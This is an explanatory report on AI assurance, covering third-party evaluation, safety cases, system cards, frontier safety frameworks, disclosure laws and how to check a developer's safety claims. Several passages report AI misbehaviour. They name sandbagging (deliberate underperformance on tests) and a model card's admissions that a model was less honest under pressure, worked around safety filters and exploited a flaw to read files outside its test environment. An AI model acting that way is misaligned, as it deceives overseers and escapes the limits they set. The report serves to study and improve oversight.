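# Assurance documents for AI systems and independent third-party evaluation

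## What AI assurance is and who provides it

AI assurance is the work of giving people good grounds for confidence in a claim about an AI system or the company behind it. The claim may be about what a model can do, how it tends to behave, how well its safeguards hold, or how carefully the company decides when to release it. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes assurance as measuring something, evaluating it and communicating the result. It says the term comes from accountancy and was also borrowed by cyber security and quality management.

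Organisations in the UK use the same AI assurance terms to mean different things, and usage also differs between countries, according to *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, research by Thinks Strategy and Insight for the UK government. So when a company announces that its model passed an independent audit, it may mean a short round of tests or a long review of its internal records.

### From a claim to a conclusion

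Assurance runs as a chain: somebody makes a claim, gathers evidence for it, submits the evidence to a check and reports a conclusion. Take the claim "this model cannot give meaningful help with a cyberattack". No test can settle it in that form, because it leaves open who is attacking, what they are attacking and how much help counts as meaningful. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out how a developer could make such a claim testable. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day.)

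The template separates familiar kinds of attack from new ones. For the familiar kinds, the developer writes scenarios that each specify an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, a technical person who is not a security expert looks for exploitable flaws in the software of critical national infrastructure. The developer then claims that the model does not raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", a more skilled class of attacker. The developer tests the least demanding scenarios first, on the reasoning that a model that is useless in those is unlikely to help with harder ones. Nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance, so for those the template relies on monitoring after release and an emergency plan for taking the system offline.

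Next the developer needs tasks that can stand in for a real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to find a hidden string of characters in a target system. One set tests the ability to find flaws, and another tests the ability to exploit them. To interpret the model's score, the testers also have to estimate how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same tasks with only internet search. They then test the model, either as an automated agent or as a tool used by human participants.

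If the model scores below the apprentice mark, a reviewer works back through the argument looking for weak steps. The exercises may not resemble real attacks closely enough. Testers under commercial pressure may have picked tasks that the model does badly on, or put too little effort into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance with better prompts, software tools or extra training. The model may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues want developers to include these possible failures, which they call defeaters, in the argument itself, and to give independent reviewers the record of the elicitation work and transcripts of individual runs.

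The evidence supports only the conclusion that, on these exercises and with this much effort, this version of the model did not raise a non-expert to apprentice level. That is a much narrower claim than the sentence at the start. The template treats each claim, including this one, as true or false, but Goemans and colleagues concede that developers will in practice hold such claims with varying confidence.

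The claim in this example is that the model lacks the relevant ability, which is the simplest kind of claim to argue. Once a model crosses the apprentice mark, the developer has to argue instead that safeguards prevent attackers from using the ability, or that the model will reliably decline to use it. Capture-the-flag scores don't support either argument. The developer would need evidence of how well the safeguards withstand attempts to defeat them, or of how the model behaves when it could do harm.

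### The stages of a model's development

An assurance conclusion applies to one version of a model, and a model goes through many versions. In training, the developer runs very large amounts of data through a neural network and adjusts its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. During this process the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, which an evaluator can compare to see how an ability developed. Further training shapes the model's behaviour, for instance by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests.

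Refusal is a safeguard in the model itself. Other safeguards are outside the model, such as filters that screen what users type and what they get back. The UK government guide illustrates the difference between a model and a system with GPT-4, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that uses it. This difference affects which version to test. A model that refuses a hacking exercise fails it however skilled it is, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes variants with minimal safeguards among the things an auditor may need. A test of what ordinary customers can get out of the product requires the released version with all its safeguards on.

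Many developers use a new model internally before the public sees it, which is called internal deployment. Some models may never leave that stage, or may go only to selected customers, and testing public products reveals little about these models. Public release usually means access through an app or a programming interface, which the developer can cut off. Some developers publish the weights instead. Anyone can then copy the model and nobody can recall it, so, as Goemans and colleagues point out, the safety argument for such a model needs more foresight from the start.

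Developers also keep changing the model and the software around it after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. In a survey of practice up to December 2025, they found that companies frequently updated their systems without giving outside assessors access to reassess them. A claim about "the model" should therefore specify the version, the date, and which safeguards were on.

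### First, second and third parties

The weight of a check depends on who carries it out. The usual terms come from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard for all kinds of testing and certification. A first-party check is one by the organisation that provides the thing being checked. The category also includes checks by investors and by outside consultants whose work the provider controls. A second party has a user's interest in the thing, as a purchaser does. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the thing.

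A developer carries out a first-party check when its own security team runs capture-the-flag exercises. A bank carries out a second-party check when it tries to break the model before signing a contract. METR, a non-profit evaluator, carried out a third-party check when it reviewed a report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work.

Writers on AI use "third party" more loosely than the ISO/IEC standard does. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that includes a colleague from another department. The standard gives regulators as an example of second parties because they represent users' interests, whereas Brundage and colleagues count testing by government institutes as third-party work. Who controls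 the assessor and what the assessor stands to gain are therefore more informative than the label.

### Evaluation, audit and certification

An evaluation, such as the capture-the-flag run, measures or describes a property of a model, a system or the organisation running it. The run yields a score, which can be sound even if nobody has decided what counts as a pass.

An auditor gathers information, judges how far the subject of the audit meets requirements set beforehand, and reports a conclusion. The UK government guide gives the example of a company that has built an AI system to sift job applicants. An outside auditor agrees the scope with the company's staff, obtains data and access to the system, and measures which applicants get through. The auditor finds that the system favours people from a certain area, which may act as a proxy for ethnicity, age or disability.

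ISO's *Conformity assessment* page defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone itself. A company that wants to show good internal governance of AI can seek a certificate against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. The certificate would cover how the company manages AI, but would not show that a particular model could not help a hacker. In accreditation, an authoritative body (UKAS in the UK) checks that certifiers and testers are themselves competent and impartial. Certificates of competence in AI assurance already exist, but no UKAS-accredited organisation had issued one by the time the UK government published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

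"Attestation" and "audit" are each used in more than one sense. The ISO/IEC definition quoted in IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) defines certification as "third-party attestation", where attestation means a formal statement, after a decision, that something has met its requirements. In AI auditing, "attestation" more often means a company's own statement that a fact is true, which is weaker evidence. Kim and colleagues reserve "audit" for checks on what a system produces, which are mostly done after deployment and are somewhat punitive. They use "assurance" for work that also examines how people built the system and helps them improve it. Brundage and colleagues include governance, security practices and internal deployment in the audit, and they propose graded AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit can give.

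### Who does the work and who relies on it

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the models, run most of the tests and publish the results in model cards and similar documents. Deployers use AI systems built on someone else's model or software. A deployer relies on the developer's assurance when it buys a system and has to offer some assurance of its own to the people it serves.

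Outside evaluators include non-profits such as METR and Transluce and commercial firms such as Irregular, which tested the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5. Huo reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding this kind of work. More than 100 signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) want every frontier company to also accept embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company.

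Governments have built their own testing bodies, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Brundage and colleagues, these bodies' pre-release tests have found safety problems that developers then fixed. In May 2026, CAISI made voluntary agreements with several leading developers for early access to new models, according to EY. Newsday (2026) reported that an executive order the following month set up a voluntary framework for federal vetting up to a month before release.

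Accounting and certification firms approach AI assurance through controls and records. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering by the accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC. It pairs SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with a certificate for AI agents that involves quarterly retesting. Desai heads a firm that sells assurance services, so she has a commercial interest in arguing for accredited assessors. But she makes a fair point that technical evaluators understand models and attacks, assurance professionals understand governance and evidence, and neither background qualifies a person to judge everything. According to the UK government roadmap, the country's AI assurance market includes 524 companies and was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, although independent third-party firms make up a fairly small part of it.

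People rely on AI assurance for different reasons. Regulators want to know whether a company has followed the rules, customers want to know whether to buy, and insurers need to price the risk. Members of the public mostly have no contract to refuse and cannot demand documents, so they depend on whatever the other groups choose or manage to get published.

### Private evidence and public proof

The company that builds a system knows more about it than anyone else, but it also benefits from a favorable report. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or approve a release early to meet a launch date. Even when acting in good faith, close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts. The Boeing 737 MAX is a grim precedent from aviation, because regulators left too much of its certification to the manufacturer. An outside evaluator escapes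 most of that pressure but may never see the training records, internal tests or incident reports. Kim and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between access and conflict of interest.

Publishing the evidence would solve the problem for only some of it, because the rest is dangerous to release or commercially valuable. Developers already withhold details of how someone might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and a full account of a safeguard helps people get round it. Evidence for the cyber claim carries a similar risk, because the better a model gets at hacking, the more its test transcripts read like instructions. Goemans and colleagues note that governments may not disclose methods of attack for national security reasons, so a developer may not know which scenarios to test. Assurance firms in the UK complain that clients withhold information to protect their business,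 and the UK government adds that some clients hold back because nobody has told them what an assessor needs and they fear giving away too much.

Outside financial auditors have long read companies' confidential material and published only their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want the same for frontier AI, with the full report going to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, and a redacted or summarised version to everybody else. The public would still have to trust the auditor, though no longer the company. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

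It therefore matters a great deal who decides on redactions. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that outside evaluators should be free to publish their findings about the company. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that a company reserving such a right has already failed on safety. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle, expects redactions to be a political and commercial question. Chiodo's position is hard to accept in full, because a cyber report may contain security-sensitive material. But readers who cannot see a removed passage cannot tell whether it was cut for good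 reason or to suit the company. An evaluator could at least state publicly whether the redactions affect its conclusion, which need not reveal any secrets.

The rules of a review can also be secret. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish the then-confidential framework the US government uses to examine frontier models. Without the framework, an outsider who hears that a model went through government review cannot find out what the reviewers were looking for. Keeping some test material private is reasonable, since developers could tune a model to pass, but that doesn't justify withholding the whole framework.

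## What developers publish about their models

Most of what outsiders know about a leading AI model comes from documents its developer wrote. A frontier safety framework sets the company's rules for severe risks, ideally before it has a model they apply to. A model card or system card reports tests of one model at its release. A risk report assesses the combined danger from all the company's models, and a safety case, like the cyber example above, gives the argument for a claim about one system. Model cards came first, and the early ones were much smaller than the documents that now have similar names.

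### From model cards to system cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) that every released machine learning model come with a one- or two-page record. They had in mind failures like the one Joy Buolamwini encountered as a graduate student at MIT, when commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Model documentation at the time, if there was any, gave buyers little warning of such problems.

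The proposed card has nine sections:

- Model details: who built the model, when, which version it is, what type, and under what licence
- Intended use: the uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses it advises against
- Factors: the groups of people, instruments and environments across which performance may vary
- Metrics: the measures of performance and the thresholds for decisions
- Evaluation data: what the developer tested the model on, and why
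- Training data: the same information for the data that went into the model, as far as possible
- Quantitative analyses: results for each group, and for combinations of groups
- Ethical considerations
- Caveats and recommendations

The quantitative analyses matter most, because an average score can hide a group for which the model works badly. Results for single groups can also hide problems where groups overlap. Mitchell and colleagues cite a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The company hired women as secretaries and Black men for its factories, so the judges saw no discrimination against women or against Black people, and overlooked that it hired hardly any Black women for either kind of work.

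From the start, the proposal allowed developers to keep proprietary training techniques secret and to give only minimal information about training data.

This format suits a model with a single use. The two sample cards cover a program that detects smiles in photographs and another that detects toxic comments. A general chatbot has no short list of intended uses, and much of its behaviour depends on filters and instructions outside the model, so developers began to write system cards that also cover these safeguards. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in 2023. As models grew more capable, the main subject also shifted from the people for whom a model works poorly to the harm it could do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, of which about three cover the standard benchmark for social bias.

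### The rules a company sets itself

A frontier safety framework sets out in advance what a developer would treat as too dangerous and how it would respond. It normally names the risks it covers, sets a threshold for each, describes the tests that show whether a model has reached the threshold, and lists the safeguards required if it has.

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons of these kinds and use them to catastrophic effect. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

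Approval stays inside the company. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee provides oversight. The developer can also revise its framework, including the thresholds, as models improve.

A framework sets out what the company has promised, but it can't show that the company keeps the promise or that the thresholds are in the right place. The wording also leaves a good deal to judgement, because "significantly help" has no obvious unit of measurement. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model has passed the CB-1 threshold.

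### Inside a current system card

A developer usually publishes the system card on the day of release, as Anthropic did with the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card on September 1, 2026. The two products are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everybody, while Mythos has looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity and goes only to vetted users. After a summary of about four pages, Anthropic divides the card as follows:

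| Section | Pages | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 3 | Training data and process, crowd workers, versions tested, external testing |
| Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations | 31 | Chemical and biological weapons, automation of AI research, update on alignment risk |
| Cyber | 14 | Hacking ability, and how well the safeguards hold |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias, elections |
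| Agentic safety | 13 | Misuse of the model as an agent, and attacks that hijack it through planted text |
| Alignment | 49 | Deception, ignored limits, evasion of oversight, behaviour during internal use |
| Model welfare | 27 | The model's apparent preferences and distress |
| Capabilities | 40 | Scores in coding, science, professional work and languages |

The biology section shows how the card connects to the framework. For CB-1, Anthropic ran two automated tests of long virology tasks. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87, both above the 0.80 mark Anthropic had set for a notable result. On a separate set of virology questions with images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic also asked specialists to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. Two chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it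 0.

Anthropic concludes from this evidence that the model may have passed CB-1, and treats it as if it had. It therefore applies the safeguards for that threshold, including real-time filters, access controls and protection against theft of the model's weights. It calls the remaining catastrophic risk low but not negligible, and refers readers to its latest risk report for the reasons. A reader who wants to follow the full reasoning therefore needs the framework for the threshold, the card for the test results, and the risk report for the argument about the remaining risk.

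Readers also have to check which version of the model produced each result. Anthropic ran several of the biology tests on an earlier version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have lowered the scores.

The card includes a fair amount of unflattering information. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors, that it sometimes worked around safety filters during internal use, and that an outside tester saw it exploit a flaw to read files beyond its test environment. These admissions are a reason to take the document seriously. But Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, chose what to include, and finished before the public had used the model. A card can't show how the model will behave once millions of people have it, or what other tests would have found.

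The card also doesn't name anyone who is answerable for it. Its table of contents lists no section for approval or signature, though it lists one in which Claude, the model being assessed, reviews the alignment assessment. By comparison, the chief executive of a listed American company must personally certify its accounts.

Anthropic kept the same layout in the card for its next models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The section numbers in Mowshowitz's commentary on the card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), match those of the September card. Mowshowitz has read many of these cards and writes that he now concentrates on what is new. A stable layout makes that possible, but it doesn't help someone opening a 200-page document for the first time. OpenAI offers such readers a short safety overview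 of GPT-6 Astra that lists the main improvements over an earlier model and refers them to the full card.

### Risk reports and safety cases

A system card covers one model, while a risk report covers any models a company is running at the time, because they share its security, monitoring and staff. Anthropic publishes a system card with every release and a risk report at intervals. It describes the risk report as an account of how its models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm, and its safeguards fit together. The August 2026 report covers the company's models and actions as of July 15. Mythos 5.1 came out almost seven weeks after that date, so its system card includes a section updating the report's argument for the new model.

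The main product of a risk report is a judgement about how much risk remains. In September Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models "low", having earlier rated it "very low". It explained in the August report that the change reflected greater uncertainty after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The card's summary gives no number for either rating, so readers can't tell how large the change was. Anthropic also redacted the public version of the August report.

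Anthropic has also written risk documents about a single model. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, starts with a threat model, an account of how the harm could come about, and then covers specific pathways. This resembles a safety case, for which Goemans and colleagues give a template covering cyber risk. Anthropic also uses similar vocabulary. The update in the September card has a part headed "Updates to claims and core argument".

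In a risk report, the developer estimates the danger and explains why it accepts it. The developer may conclude that the danger has grown. A safety case instead requires the developer to argue that a specific system is safe enough for a specific use, and to support every step of the argument with evidence. The natural time to write a safety case is before deciding whether to release a model or start using it internally.

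In older industries, companies submit their safety cases to a regulator. The operator of an offshore oil installation in British waters, for example, must get the regulator to accept its case before starting work. AI developers have no such regulator, and neither California nor the EU requires them to publish a safety case under that name. A developer that writes one therefore approves its own argument. Even a good safety case applies only to uses within its scope, and it fails if one of its main assumptions is false.

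### What the law requires

Publishing any of this was voluntary until California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to bring it close to the Californian law, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also contains disclosure duties.

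The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of general-purpose models. Its accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing and following it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. The table shows who receives what under the Californian, New York and EU rules.

| Source of the duty | What the public gets | What only officials or customers get |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The framework; a transparency report with each new frontier model, including summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use; reports of critical safety incidents |
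| New York, amended RAISE Act | Documents much like California's | Incident reports, within 72 hours |
| EU, Model Documentation Form | Nothing compulsory | The full form for the EU's AI Office and national authorities if they ask; part of it for companies that build on the model |
| EU, Safety and Security Model Report | A summary, where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The full report, for the AI Office |

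SB 53 lets a developer put the transparency report inside a system card, so companies that already published thorough cards had little to add. The law has a greater effect on frameworks because it makes voluntary promises enforceable. A large developer must publish a framework and follow it, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. But the company still writes the thresholds, so a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one. Anthropic now keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law and the EU code, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

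SB 53 also allows a developer to redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must tell readers what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

EU officials can obtain more information about models than the public can, including much of what is hardest for anyone else to find. The Model Documentation Form has fields for the model's design, training process, data, computing power and energy use. The Model Report sets out the developer's risk assessment and its reasons for releasing the model. The Act itself also requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training.

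### How complete the documents are

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the most complete measure of what companies disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use after release.

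The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models. Seven agreed, half as many as the year before. For six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers gathered public information themselves with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies then had a chance to respond, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

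The average final score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and Writer and AI21 Labs also scored well. All three sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta ranked in the middle, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, and the fall since then is partly due to changes in the method. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made several of the rest stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, and now has to list the abilities it trained for. The drop in voluntary reports probably lowered scores as well, because companies had used those reports in 2024 to publish new information. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs gave figures for computing power, energy and carbon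 emissions in 2024 but withheld them in 2025, even though it was one of the top scorers that year.

Companies disclose the least about how they made their models. On average, they earned 15% of the points for the properties of their training data and 26% for computing power. Ten of the 13 published none of the key information on environmental impact. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

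Companies disclose much more about testing, but unevenly. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, which help to sell the models. Only four evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release, and only three reported how well their safeguards worked. Seven disclosed risk thresholds. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorised answers.

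A system card can run to 200 pages and describe a model's test performance in detail, yet disclose almost nothing about what went into the model. Anthropic's September card covers training data and process in less than a page, and describes the data as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. *Behold Mythos!*, a deeplearning.ai article about the earlier Mythos 5, lists the number of parameters, the architecture, and the training data and methods as undisclosed.

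The Index measures disclosure, so a company can earn a point for openly describing a poor practice, or even for explaining that a supplier holds the information. Every indicator has equal weight, whether it concerns an organisation chart or a risk evaluation. This edition covers flagship models as of May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, before SB 53 came into force, so it can't show whether the new laws have improved disclosure.

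### Late, missing and corrected cards

Developers have sometimes released models to the public before publishing a card describing their risks, or without publishing one at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, after telling TechCrunch that the release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August.

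Two of these companies relied on a label they had applied themselves. SB 53 makes this harder, because it defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it and requires the transparency report by the time of deployment. Developers could still dispute whether an update needs a new report, since the law requires one only for a new or "substantially modified" model.

A card that comes out on time may still change afterwards. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised the alignment section six days later. The revision explains which tests the company had built after training, and adds that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Anyone who read only the original version missed this caveat, which affects how much readers can rely on the whole section.

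Anthropic has made similar corrections. A day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it removed a quotation that had come from a different model and corrected its account of findings by the outside group Eleos AI Research. Three days after publishing the *Alignment Risk Update* on the same model, it clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. It corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publication, changing the model name on several figures and the effort setting at which Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark.

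Public changelogs are much better than silent edits, and some errors are inevitable in documents this long written to meet a launch date. But journalists and customers read the card in the first days after a release, when it may still contain those errors. Anyone who relies on a card should record the date of the version they used and recheck the changelog before making a decision.

### How much to publish

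The argument for publishing more is that outsiders need the details to use the results. Wan and colleagues point out that a reader can't put test scores in context without knowing about the training data. If a company doesn't say which safeguard addresses which risk, an outside tester will struggle to test whether the safeguard works. Wan and colleagues also take IBM's 95 points as evidence that secrecy is mostly a choice, since nothing in the industry prevented IBM from disclosing almost everything.

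Developers withhold some material because it is dangerous and some because it is commercially valuable. In the September card, Anthropic gives the experts' ratings of the weapons scenarios they developed with the model but does not describe the scenarios, an omission that is hard to object to. The commercial secrets include the mix of training data and how a company divides its computing power. Developers also have legal reasons to withhold information. Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from naming their data sources, and that reporting a risk could help people who later sue over it.

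The safety argument applies to only a small part of the information that developers leave out. A terrorist gains nothing from knowing how much electricity a training run used, or whether the test questions had leaked into the training data. Even on security, where secrecy is easiest to justify, eight of the 13 companies in the Index described how they protect their models' weights from theft. The eight included Anthropic and Google, although both cite security as a reason for not disclosing information on other indicators.

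The commercial argument for withholding information is stronger than the comparison with IBM suggests. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million. A company that spends far more to stay ahead of its rivals loses more by disclosing its methods. Still, it could publish many of the missing items as rounded figures without revealing much, and it could show the sensitive ones to a regulator, as the EU's form allows. Disclosure to a regulator helps the public only if officials have the staff to read what they receive and are willing to act on it.

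Legal exposure discourages companies from disclosing problems, though it is a poor reason to leave readers uninformed. A developer that reports a model breaking out of its test environment risks bad press and perhaps a lawsuit, while a competitor that stays silent about a similar incident avoids both. Voluntary disclosure therefore puts the more candid company at a disadvantage. Requiring every large developer to report such incidents removes much of this disadvantage, provided that someone checks whether the reports are complete.

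## How to check a published safety claim against its evidence

A reader who has only the published document can't rerun the developer's tests. They can still work out what the developer is claiming, what evidence it offers, and whether that evidence is strong enough. This order works for most claims:

1. Write the claim down as a single sentence that could turn out to be false. If it covers two abilities, split it.
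2. Find the threshold, meaning the result that would have led the developer to the opposite conclusion. Note whether the developer chose it before or after testing.
3. Find the test behind the claim, and ask how closely its tasks resemble the harm.
4. Check which version of the model the testers used, on what date and with which safeguards.
5. Check the elicitation, including prompts, tools, computing budget and number of attempts.
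6. Count the questions and the runs, and look for a margin of error.
7. Find out who or what the developer compared the model with, and whether both took the same test.
8. Ask whether the conclusion follows, or whether the evidence only supports a weaker one.

Meta (2026) concludes in its June report on the model Muse Spark Contemplating that its existing mitigations are still "adequate safeguards". As an example, it cites the model's "state-of-the-art refusal" on benchmarks about hazardous work in chemistry and biology. But "state of the art" only compares the model with other models, and a model can refuse more often than all of them and still answer too many harmful requests. To judge whether the safeguards are adequate, the reader needs a threshold, such as the share of harmful requests that may get through. The reader would also want to know whether the testers disguised their requests,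 as a determined attacker would. Unless the body of the report settles both points, the refusal scores support only the narrower claim that this model refuses these test requests at least as often as other models do.

Sometimes the search ends at step 3 because there is no test to find. Google's launch post for Gemini Flash 2.0 mentioned a review by an internal safety committee, but *EvalCards* (2025) points out that this gave readers no evidence for assessing the model's safety.

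Step 2 can also mislead because a developer may have several thresholds for one risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records a model that had crossed the early-warning threshold for a level of cyber risk, while its developer classed the level itself as unreached. These statements can both be true because an early warning is supposed to come before the level is reached. A reader who saw only "unreached" would miss how close the model was to that level.

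### The STREAM checklist

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned questions like these into a standard for reporting tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, though many of its 28 criteria would suit other risks.

| Category | Criteria | What the report should tell the reader |
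|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which ability and threat the test concerns; which scores would rule the ability in or out; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number of questions; answer format and scoring; who wrote and checked the answer key; who or what graded the answers, how, and with how much agreement |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Exact version; active safeguards and attempts to get round them; prompts, tools and resource limits |
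| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores; margin of error and number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human participants were, how they scored and under what conditions; or why there were none, and what comparison replaces them |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and the evidence for it; what would have proved it wrong; a forecast for the near future; how long staff had to consider the results before release; any disagreements |

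Each criterion has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and a fuller one, worth a whole point. For example, a report earns half a point for giving a margin of error, such as a 95% confidence interval, and a whole point if it also gives the number of runs. A developer can leave out dangerous details without losing points if it shares them with an independent body that vouches for them in the report. McCaslin and colleagues think a report gives outsiders enough to scrutinise the tests only if it fully satisfies every criterion that applies.

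STREAM grades how tests are reported and leaves readers to judge the quality of the tests. A developer could earn full marks for a badly designed test if the report describes it well enough for readers to see the flaws. To earn credit, information must also be in the report itself, so human scores that appear only in a benchmark's original paper don't count.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, which predate it. It grades each test separately. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The best-reported test in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the best-reported in Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report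 met 5 of 19.

A report combining the best practice from all three would have met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, and eight of them fully. None of the reports met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, full details of the elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. A reader following the steps above would therefore have been unable to complete steps 2, 3 and 5. All three graders had helped to write STREAM, and they accept that others might grade differently. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them. The scores are also more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues thought reports were becoming more detailed.

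Other scores for published documentation are harder to use. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used language models to score the completeness of documentation for 50 models, with 45% of the weight on safety evaluation and critical risks. The documentation of xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, and that of most other providers scored below 60%. Yet xAI came joint last in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives much more weight to training data and computing power. A general transparency score depends heavily on what the scorers chose to count, and it doesn't show whether the evidence supports a particular claim.

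### The test and the comparison group

Developers often modify a test and keep its name. In the Virology Capabilities Test, a model has to find what went wrong in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 report used a format with one correct answer per question, and o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%, so the new model looked no more capable. The test's designers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, recommend a harder format in which the model must pick out every correct answer. Reed and colleagues report that o3 scored 44% and o1 35% in that format, so the easier one had probably concealed a real improvement. OpenAI hadn't ignored SecureBio's recommendation, which was published only after the o3 report.

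The answer key may be wrong too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge. The official answers to 16 of them were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answers such a question correctly loses a mark, so these errors can make a dangerous ability look weaker than it is. Leaked questions can make it look stronger. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, recommends looking for scores on problems released after the model's training data ends.

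A score also needs a baseline. Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. This comparison is also flawed because the experts had taken the virology test in its harder format.

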